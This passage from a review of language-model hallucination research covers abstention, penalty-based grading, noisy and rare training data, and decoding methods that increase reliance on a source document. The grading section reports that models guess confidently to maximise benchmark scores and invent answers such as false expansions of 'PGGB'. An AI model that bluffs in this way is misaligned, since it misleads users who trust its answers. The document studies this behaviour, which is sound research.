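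To show the downside of this, they simulated 25,000 answers, of which 75% were right. They drew the confidence scores of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results for real models, and adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. They then assumed that the model would answer only above a certain level of confidence. Raising that level enough to cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5% also discarded 52% of the right answers.

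Out of 1,000 questions, such a model would go from 750 right and 250 wrong answers to 360 right and 50 wrong, declining the other 590. About 12% of the answers it gave would still be wrong.

The loss depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The simulation had an AUROC of 0.71, and Yona and colleagues found that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85, the same reduction in errors would still mean losing about 28% of the right answers. The loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

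These losses come from artificial data, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it for any actual model. Some researchers expect better methods of reading a model's internal state to separate truth from error more sharply. Yona and colleagues doubt that this would work for the whole range of obscure facts. They acknowledge that, under their own proposal, a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, regardless of its actual confidence.

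### Retrieved evidence

An annotator can also search for documents after the model has answered, and check the answer against them. These documents serve as a kind of source, but they weren't part of the model's input, and they may not be complete or current. A search about the Olympics might return an article from August 2021 that supports the answer "Tokyo", or one from 2024 that contradicts it. Bang and colleagues left web searches out of LongWiki because checking against newer pages would test factual accuracy rather than consistency with the training data.

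A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. For each claim in LongWiki, the checking program retrieves the five most similar Wikipedia passages and counts the claim in the model's favor only if they support it. A true detail that Wikipedia omits therefore lowers the score as much as a false one. NonExistentRefusal includes an invented Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and the evidence that it does not exist is a web search that returned no results, but a small shop could easily exist without appearing in a search index. In Cao and colleagues' study of summaries, about half of the details that had no basis in the source article were true.

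If the model runs the search itself and reads the results before answering, the prompt contains a source again, so context faithfulness applies. Yona and colleagues want models to search only when their confidence is low, to avoid needless searches. That rule would not help with the Olympics question, because a model that names Tokyo nine times out of ten has high confidence and would be unlikely to search.

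### When a model should not answer

A translation system rarely has a good reason to decline, because its source sentence nearly always contains what the translation needs. A summarizer can leave out whatever the article does not mention. But a closed-book question includes no text that supplies the answer, and Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no available answer, however large the model is or however well it searches. The right response to those questions is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the answer is not known.

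Models often answer when they should abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. A reliable human assistant would have asked for more context or admitted not knowing.

Questions about a document can lack an answer too. FaithEval, one of the existing tests that Bang and colleagues recommend for intrinsic hallucination, includes passages that do not contain the answer, and models often give one anyway. Anyone can see from the passage that the answer is missing, so the right response is the same for every model, whereas in closed-book answering it depends on what a particular model has learned.

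This makes abstention difficult to teach. A developer could train a model on obscure questions paired with "I don't know", but if the model can already answer one of them, that example teaches it to express unwarranted doubt. An example that supplies an answer the model hasn't learned teaches it to answer confidently when it lacks the information. Yona and colleagues add that the right examples change during training, because the set of questions the model can answer changes.

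### How grading rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on grading that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 20% confident that somebody's birthday is March 7, guessing that date earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A guess has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

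Now suppose each wrong answer costs L points. The expected score of a guess with confidence p is

p − (1 − p)L

which is greater than 0 only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the guess at 20% confidence has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. The table shows how larger penalties raise the confidence a model needs before it should answer. Abstaining always scores 0.

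| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score at 20% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

(The original 2025 paper gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

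Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair response that contains hallucinations.

Subtracting one point for each wrong answer can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini had fewer correct answers, but with the penalty it scores −5 points per 100 questions, against −56 for o4-mini. The ranking also reverses on the Wikipedia questions in HalluLens. GPT-4o answered far more of them correctly than Llama 3.1 405B, but it was wrong on 43% of all the questions and Llama on only 12%, so with the penalty Llama leads by 20 points to 9.

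A "hallucination rate" can depend on how abstentions are counted, which the phrase itself doesn't show. GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 21% of all SimpleQA questions. Bang and colleagues would divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted, which gives 57%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduces another closed-book test, divides wrong guesses by the number of questions to which the model does not know the answer. If that means every question it did not answer correctly, the rate is 25%.

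Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can abstain when errors are harmful and guess when they aren't. They tested whether this would give developers more reason to adopt a simple technique for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the technique lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Judging by the reported scores, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. Gemini therefore lost about one in seven of its right answers and two thirds of its wrong ones. This is a better tradeoff than in Yona and colleagues' simulation, but the comparison is loose, because removing the last few errors usually means losing more right answers per error.

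When the questions stated the scoring rule, the technique improved all four models' scores at every penalty. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain. Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even with the rule stated, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

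*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of their argument, contends that better grading cannot remove the source of the problem, because a model cannot detect that it lacks grounds for an answer and abstention is just another pattern learned from text. This goes too far, because if models had no information about their own errors, the AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collected would be close to 0.5. Training can also use that information. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Abstention may well be a learned pattern, but it can still depend, at least roughly, on how likely the model's answer is to be correct.

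Scores have risen quickly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test that penalizes errors but not abstentions. Its scale runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. At its launch in 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, but scores 46, so Gemini must give fewer wrong answers and abstain more often.

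## Noisy training data and facts seen too rarely

Grading can explain why a model guesses, but not why it lacks the right answer. Translation and summarization researchers often traced wrong output to noisy training data, which is hard to avoid when developers collect training pairs automatically from the web.

### Mismatched sentence pairs

Raunak and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 21,000 pairs of unrelated sentences to 160,000 German-English sentence pairs, so that about 12% of the data was wrong. They did this in four different ways, trained a small Transformer on each mixture, and trained another without added noise. They then had each system translate 21 sentences and counted the hallucinations by hand.

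| Added pairs | German to English, out of 21 | English to German, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 21,000 different sources with 21,000 different targets | 7 hallucinations | 3 hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources that share 21 targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copies of a training target | 2 hallucinations, both copies |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | 16 that repeat a phrase | 10 that repeat a phrase |
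| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | Wrong targets reproduced exactly | Wrong targets reproduced exactly |

Different kinds of noise in the training data led to different kinds of hallucination. When many source sentences were paired with the same few translations, the system sometimes gave one of those translations for a new sentence. For example, it translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation as one about a football player's victory. When one source sentence was paired with many translations, the output tended to repeat itself.

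In the last two rows, the 21 test sentences were part of the added data, so the results show only what a system does with sentences it has learned wrongly. The second and third rows are better evidence, because those systems had never seen the source sentences. BLEU scores on an ordinary test set hardly changed (for German to English, 33.3 to 34.0 with noise and 33.7 without), so a developer who looked only at average quality would have missed the problem.

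Hallucinations can also multiply when one model's output becomes another model's training data. The original training set contained 41 likely hallucinations, by an approximate automatic count. When the system without added noise translated the same source sentences, its output contained 120, while the output of the system trained on shared targets contained 688.

The added noise was cruder than what developers usually find on the web. In *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024), randomly paired sentences were rated 1.2 for how well they agree in meaning, while real mismatched pairs were rated 3.1. Raunak and colleagues showed that noise can cause hallucinations, but their rates don't measure how many hallucinations ordinary noise causes.

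### Headlines with facts from elsewhere

In summarization, the mismatch between a text and its summary is often a single detail. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 news headlines from a standard training set and found that 35% contained a fact missing from the accompanying text. One headline gave Thursday as the day a Microsoft upgrade would be available, but the text didn't include a day.

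They argue that the usual training objective gives such headlines too much influence. This objective, called log loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the human-written target. The loss is 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. To avoid very large losses, the model has to assign some probability to days that no text mentions, such as "Thursday".

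Their remedy, loss truncation, starts with ordinary training and then skips the examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that these are mostly the bad ones. Headlines that needed outside facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's content was in the article. Headlines from the model trained with 60% of the examples skipped scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. However, Kang and Hashimoto also generated many headlines each time and chose from the most probable tenth. They didn't report a factuality score for loss truncation without this filter, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from cleaner data.

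Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tried the method on five collections of summaries and simplified texts. They also tried removing unsupported material directly, by deleting either the sentence that contained it or the whole training example. The table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one name, number, date or similar item missing from the source.

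| Collection | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Sentences deleted | Examples dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum (news) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

In the Cochrane collection, for example, some expert-written summaries include a sentence giving the date up to which the evidence is current, although the source doesn't mention one. The models learned to write this sentence too, but filled in wrong dates.

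Loss truncation did little for XSum because bad examples were hard to recognize by their loss. After one pass through the training data, the average loss was 0.049 for examples with unsupported items and 0.043 for the others. Dropping the bad examples removed 46% of the training set, yet 69% of the model's summaries still contained something unsupported. This is weaker evidence than it looks that noise is only a small part of the problem, because Flores and Cohan started from a version of BART that had already been trained on XSum, including the bad examples. A fair test would remove those examples before the model is trained on XSum at all.

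### When language models translate

Dedicated translation systems learn from pairs of sentences and their translations, while language models can do the same task with very few such pairs. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that 32 pairs were enough for Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, to translate as well as comparable chatbots. If mismatched pairs caused the hallucinations in dedicated systems, language models should produce fewer hallucinations, or different ones.

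Early results fit this expectation only partly. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues studied M2M, a family of dedicated translation systems trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. The systems hallucinated on average in 11% to 15% of translations between English and languages with little training data, though a few language pairs with very high rates account for much of this. For languages with plenty of data, the rate was at most 0.025%.

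More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text. Different M2M models often produced the same toxic sentence for unrelated source texts. The researchers found exact matches for these sentences in the web data behind the training set. This is probably the most direct evidence that noisy training data causes hallucinations, because it connects specific hallucinations in a large system to specific bad translations.

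Guerreiro and colleagues also had ChatGPT retranslate ordinary sentences on which M2M had hallucinated, and for languages with little data its translations were consistently better. They measured its overall hallucination rate only on sentences with small errors inserted, such as misspellings. It hallucinated in 0.06% of these translations into languages with little data, against 0.30% for the largest M2M model. For languages with a moderate amount of data, ChatGPT did worse than that model, at 0.18% against 0.02%. When it failed on these sentences, it answered in the wrong language, added material or declined to translate. It never produced the endless repetitions common in older systems.

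Later work found similar changes. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Vasileva and Sim, who work for a translation company, describe language models that apologize for not translating profanity or explain why "1/3" needs no translation. A model would learn these chatbot habits from examples of helpful conversation. The hardest errors to detect are small and plausible. One Dutch translation changed "its" missile program to North Korea's. The source doesn't name the country, so the model probably supplied it from parametric knowledge, much as summarizers do when they add a politician's first name. Vasileva and Sim still found some endless repetition. They don't report how common each type of error is.

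Language models don't always hallucinate less in languages with more data. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used a model based on Llama 2 to translate 500,000 English sentences into each of five languages. It hallucinated in 0.08% of the translations into Icelandic and 0.46% of those into Chinese, although far more Chinese text is available. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals made hallucinations more likely.

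Tang and colleagues then collected the model's own hallucinations, paired each with a better translation, and trained the model to prefer the better one. This reduced hallucinations by 96% on average, and by 89% in three languages for which they had supplied no examples. They did not have to clean the original training data. Noisy data could still be the cause, since a remedy can work without addressing the cause, but developers may not need to find the noise to reduce hallucinations.

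Some failures seem unrelated to bad training pairs. When asked to translate a sentence, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sometimes replied to it or continued it instead. According to *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), amplifying one internal feature corrected this in several languages. The model could evidently translate the sentences but hadn't treated them as text to translate.

At the other extreme, models barely know some languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that models often hallucinated translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, for an entire set of medical conversations. Many of these translations had religious themes. This could be because religious texts are among the few works that people translate into many small languages, but the paper does not test this explanation.

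The content of hallucinated translations seems to follow the training data, but comparing old and new systems does not isolate the data's effect, because the models also differ in size, design and later training. Zhu and colleagues come closer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on translations whose targets they had deliberately made worse, in some cases by translating word by word. The model learned to translate word by word too, producing sentences such as "The find I honestly said very annoying." Bad German did more harm than bad Hausa, a language in which Llama 2 had little ability. The researchers suggest that a model imitates flaws more readily in a language it handles well. As few as 32 bad examples may be enough to lower translation quality, though the study did not measure hallucination.

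### Correct answers that act as noise

A closed-book training example has no source text to compare the answer with. But even a correct answer can act as noise if the fact is missing from the model's parametric knowledge, because the example may train the model to make claims that this knowledge doesn't support. The same example would be harmless for a model that had already learned the fact, so nobody can identify this noise by reading the data alone.

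In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with short factual questions, such as where a town is located. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, using ten different prompts and some random sampling. They called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong, and highly known if the model's most probable answer was right for all ten prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of correct answers that were the same size but had different proportions of unknown facts.

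The model learned the unknown facts slowly. If training stopped when performance peaked, these facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. If training continued until the model had memorized everything, accuracy dropped. For a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on new questions fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

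A simple equation describes the pattern. Let K and U be the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Learning the unknown half of a mixed training set should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The measured drop was close to this, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of questions. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

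Gekhman and colleagues prevented most of this by replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell much further, from 57% to 22%.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common among them. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the researchers labeled half of the unfamiliar questions B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's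 predictions moved toward an even spread, and the second's toward B and C.

They found the same with trivia questions. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions also said it more often to unfamiliar test questions. When the researchers attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model's responses did not depend on familiarity. The effect depended on the labels matching the gaps in the model's knowledge.

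A newer experiment raises doubts about whether imitation explains all of the harm. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares imitation with interference, in which learning a new fact damages stored facts about similar things. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented place had a code for a name, such as "Loc_fcfb42", there was no such effect, even with many new facts. If imitation were the main cause, the two kinds of name should have been about equally harmful, because in both cases the model learned to assert something it didn't know.

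*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. The paper also criticizes earlier experiments for mixing different types of knowledge in training.

The two explanations can both be right, because they account for different errors. Interference explains why PaLM 2-S lost facts it had already learned. Imitation better explains the results of Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model already could not answer, so there was no stored fact to damage. Only imitation resembles the old diagnosis, in which a model learns from bad training pairs that unsupported statements are acceptable.

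Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers, so it was unclear whether their finding would apply to ordinary chatbot training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect in open-domain instruction data and lists other studies that found it in longer texts.

### Errors from clean data

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a model could still be bound to make errors even if its developer removed every false statement from the training data and never fine-tuned it on a fact it lacked. Their proof uses a statistical idea, often credited to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, that the number of things seen exactly once indicates how much has not been seen at all.

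Suppose, for example, that the training data contain N independent statements, each correctly giving one person's birthday. Let qᵢ be the probability that any one statement is about person i, and suppose users later ask about person i with the same probability.

1. The chance that person i never appears in the data is (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ. The expected share of questions about people the model has never seen is therefore U = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᴺ.
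2. The chance that person i appears exactly once is Nqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all people and dividing by N gives the expected share of statements about people who appear only once, S = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives S − U = Σ qᵢ²(1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is never more than 1/N. With a large training set, S and U are practically equal.
4. If all 365 dates are equally likely, any date the model gives for an unseen person has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that always answers will therefore have an expected error rate of at least U × 364/365.

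Now suppose 200,000 of a million statements are about people who appear only once. S is then 20%, so we should expect about 20% of questions to be about people who aren't in the training data. The model will get at least 19.9% of all questions wrong, even if it has memorized every statement perfectly.

People who appear once in the training data are counted here only to estimate the rate of guaranteed errors, which are about people who don't appear at all. A model with a perfect memory would get the people who do appear right. Real models also forget, so their error rates can be higher.

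Kalai and Vempala dealt with models that generate statements without a prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and allowed the model to abstain. They also proved a more general inequality, which compares generating statements with judging whether statements are valid. Imagine a pile in which half of the statements are valid ones, drawn as in the training data, and half are drawn at random from all possible errors. We use the model to sort the pile by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If it wrongly accepts a tenth of the errors, those errors alone must make up more than a tenth of its output, since each has a probability above 1/|E|. Taking wrongly rejected valid statements into account as well gives

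generation error ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of the training data that they make up.

The result assumes that the facts are arbitrary (the model can't infer one from another), that the questions resemble the training data, and that the model is roughly calibrated. A model could avoid every error by abstaining on all unseen people, but it would then abstain more often than abstentions appear in its training text, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore apply the bound to pretrained models, and they attribute the guessing that persists after later training to how models are graded.

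The inequality also shows why a birth certificate in the prompt helps so much. A good enough model can then tell the correct date from the 364 wrong ones, so its sorting error can be zero and the inequality no longer guarantees any errors.

If rare facts cause many errors, we might expect models to do worse in languages with less text, but the evidence is mixed. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) reports that, across 30 languages, hallucination rates adjusted for answer length seem unrelated to how much text a language has online. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found higher rates in languages with less text, especially Icelandic, but they compared only four languages. A model might also learn a fact in English and use it in Icelandic, so the amount of text in one language is a poor measure of how often the model has seen a fact.

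Rare data also caused trouble in translation, though in a different way. Raunak and colleagues measured how much a system's translation of a sentence depended on that sentence being in its training data. The sentences with the highest scores tended to be unusual, such as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble." Adding a common word at the beginning triggered a hallucination for 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences, but for only one of 100 others. The systems had been trained on these sentences and still had the source text to translate from. They failed because they had memorized unusual examples without learning how to translate variations of them.

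### Tracing false claims to their origins

Real training data are very noisy. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a study in which Google searches returned conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions. A model that states a false claim may have learned it from a web page with bad information, forgotten a correct claim, or made the false one up.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these cases apart in *HALoGEN*. They gave 14 language models nearly 11,000 prompts in nine areas, including programming and summarization, and used programs to check each claim in the responses. Even the best models got up to 86% of their claims wrong in the worst areas. The researchers then searched large collections of pretraining text for the origins of some errors. They classified an error as Type A if the correct fact was in the data, Type B if the false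 claim was there or the model had taken a claim out of context, and Type C if the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false claim.

How the errors related to the training data depended on the subject. When models recommended software packages that didn't exist, the invented names often appeared in the pretraining text, so cleaner data might help. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was often in the data. Cleaner data would not help with those errors, and the argument about unseen facts doesn't explain them, because the models had been trained on the correct fact and failed to retain or recall it.

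Finding an error in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned it there. A package name could appear on a web page, but the model might still have produced it by combining common words. Researchers would have to remove the page and retrain the model to be sure.

### What cleaner data can be expected to fix

The original diagnosis, noisy training data, still explains some failures of context faithfulness. Models learn to add material the source doesn't support when their training targets do the same, as the invented dates in the Cochrane summaries and the toxic Tamil sentences show. This probably matters most in fine-tuning, where a few examples can change how a model approaches a task. But noise doesn't explain why a model replies to a sentence instead of translating it.

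Noise is probably a minor cause of errors about world facts compared with missing knowledge. Some false answers repeat false text, and cleaning the training data would remove those. Many others concern facts that the model never saw or didn't retain, which cleaning doesn't supply. The older research's idea that a model learns from its training examples when to make unsupported claims still applies. But for closed-book answers, developers have to compare those examples with what the model knows instead of with a source.

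Nobody seems to have tested both problems in one controlled experiment. Researchers could train small models from scratch on text about an invented world, so the researchers would know every fact and how often it appeared. They could independently vary the share of false statements, the share of facts that appear only once, and the share of training summaries that add unsupported details. Each model would then summarize documents and answer closed-book questions. If the causes are largely separate, bad summaries in training should affect only the summaries, and rare facts should affect only the closed-book answers. If models trained on bad summaries also gave more false answers from memory than other models with the same level of knowledge, that would be good evidence for a shared cause.

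## Relying too little on the source

A translation system can ignore its source even when every pair in its training data is correct, because it can often produce a plausible next word from the prefix (the text it has generated so far) alone. Researchers had long suspected that systems hallucinate when they rely too heavily on the prefix, but they had no direct way to measure that reliance.

### How much of a prediction comes from the source

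Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, found a way to divide each prediction between the two. Their method, layerwise relevance propagation, starts from the score that the network gave to its chosen token and works backward through the layers. At every layer it splits each unit's share of the score among the units that contributed to it, in proportion to their contributions. The total never changes, so the shares that finally reach the input tokens add up to 1:

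R(source) + R(prefix) = 1

They applied this to Transformers that translate English into French and averaged the results over 1,000 sentence pairs. The source's share fell as the translation went on. It fell much further when they replaced the prefix with words from an unrelated French sentence, even when the replacement was only one token long.

When given an unrelated prefix, a system trained with ordinary teacher forcing relied less on the source than one trained with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations the system generates. Randomly replacing 10% of the target words during training also made systems rely more on the source, while replacing source words made them rely on it less. This is expected, since a system should learn to rely less on whichever text is unreliable in training. Systems trained on more sentence pairs (up to 30 million) generally relied more on the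 source and concentrated on fewer of its tokens.

Voita and colleagues conclude that exposure bias makes a system more prone to hallucinate, although they measured how large a share the source contributed to predictions, not the number of hallucinations. The link between the two comes from earlier experiments by Wang and Sennrich, who found that minimum risk training reduced hallucinations.

These shares are misleading for closed-book answers. They cover only the input tokens, so the knowledge in the model's weights gets no share. The first token of any output has no prefix, so the source's share for that token is always exactly 1. If we treat the question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature as the source, its share for the first token of "Murakami" is 1, although the question contains no information about who won. In a language model, the source often competes with parametric knowledge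 more than with the prefix, and most later research compares the source with parametric knowledge.

### Subtracting the score without a source

Changing how the system chooses each token can also increase its reliance on the source, without retraining the model. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suspected that a summarizer defaults to common phrases when it is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. In the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, average entropy was higher at the first token of a hallucination than at supported tokens (4.2 compared with 3.7 for a Transformer, and 3.1 compared with 2.4 for BART).

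Their remedy applies only when the entropy H reaches a threshold τ. With x as the article, each candidate token y then gets the score

log p(y | prefix, x) − λ log p(y | prefix)

Below the threshold, the score is just the first term. The second term comes from a separate language model that does not see the article, so a word that would be likely after any article loses points. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the article and the token, which measures how much the article raises the token's probability. (Other researchers use mutual information as a measure of uncertainty, which is a different application.)

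One automatic measure of factual consistency rose slightly, from 0.155 to 0.167 for the Transformer and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, but another fell for both models. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first measure more because its developers trained it for XSum. They also rescored the annotated summaries. For BART, the penalty lowered the scores of hallucinated and supported tokens by the same average amount, 0.07, although it lowered the score of the first token of a hallucination by more, 0.13. The method therefore did little to separate hallucinated tokens from supported ones in BART, the better model.

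Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, brought the same idea to language models under the name context-aware decoding. They use one model for both scores and run it once with the document and once without. If c is the document and x the question, the adjusted probability of a token y is proportional to

p(y | c, x, prefix) × [p(y | c, x, prefix) / p(y | x, prefix)]^α

In terms of logits, which are the model's raw scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, this is the same as

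softmax[(1 + α) logit(y | c, x, prefix) − α logit(y | x, prefix)]

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and larger values give the document more influence. The method has no entropy threshold, so it adjusts every token.

In one of their examples, LLaMA reads a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers "Two" when asked how many times Argentina has won. Suppose "Two" and "Three" are the only possible tokens, α is 1, and the model assigns the following made-up probabilities:

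| Token | With the document | Without it | Ratio | Probability with the document × ratio | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The document makes "Three" four times as likely, but "Two" starts out so much more likely that ordinary decoding would still choose it. The adjustment puts "Three" first, as it would for any α above about 0.23. With λ at 1 and the entropy above the threshold, Van der Poel and colleagues' score would also choose "Three", because it would rank the tokens only by the ratio of their probabilities with and without the document.

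Shi and colleagues tested the method on summaries and on questions accompanied by a document. In the question set NQ-Swap, the document contains a random name in place of the correct answer, and a response counts as right if it repeats that name. The table shows scores without and with the adjustment. For summaries, the score is an automatic measure of factual consistency.

| Model | XSum summaries | Questions, original document | Questions, altered document |
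|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 38.2 → 45.6 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 42.2 → 63.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 16.1 → 36.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 47.7 → 66.4 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 29.8 → 35.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

The gains were much larger than in the earlier study, at least for models without instruction training. Among OPT models of different sizes, the larger ones gained more on the altered documents, which suggests that they relied more on what they had learned in training. FLAN-T5's instruction training had included the original questions, and the adjustment made its answers to them slightly worse. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is a later attempt to avoid losses in neutral cases.

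### Why the correction vanishes without a document

In closed-book answering, c is empty, so the two runs of the model are identical. The ratio p(y | x, prefix) / p(y | x, prefix) is 1 for every token, and raising it to any power still gives 1. Without the document about Argentina, "Two" keeps its probability of 0.9 however large α is. Shi and colleagues point out that an irrelevant document also has no effect if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

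We could treat the question as the source and subtract the score each token would get without it. This would penalize answers that are likely after any question. But "Murakami" might gain as much from the question about the Nobel Prize as "Fosse" does, since people have often named Murakami as a likely winner. The difference between the two scores measures how relevant an answer is to the question, and a false answer can be highly relevant.

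Shi and colleagues tested a similar adjustment on tasks where the context is an instruction, such as completing "Better late than" with a quote that ends in the word "early". The adjustment raised LLaMA 30B's score on these tasks from 25.8 to 50.6. It could help here because the instruction contains the required word, whereas a factual question does not contain its answer.

### Measuring attention to the context

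Other methods try to detect low source reliance while the model is generating. In a Transformer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, calculated for each head the average weight per token of the context, A(context), and per newly generated token, A(new):

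lookback ratio = A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)]

For example, an attention head that gives context tokens an average weight of 0.003 and new tokens 0.001 has a ratio of 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.001), or 0.75. A simple classifier combines the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B to estimate whether the context supports a stretch of text.

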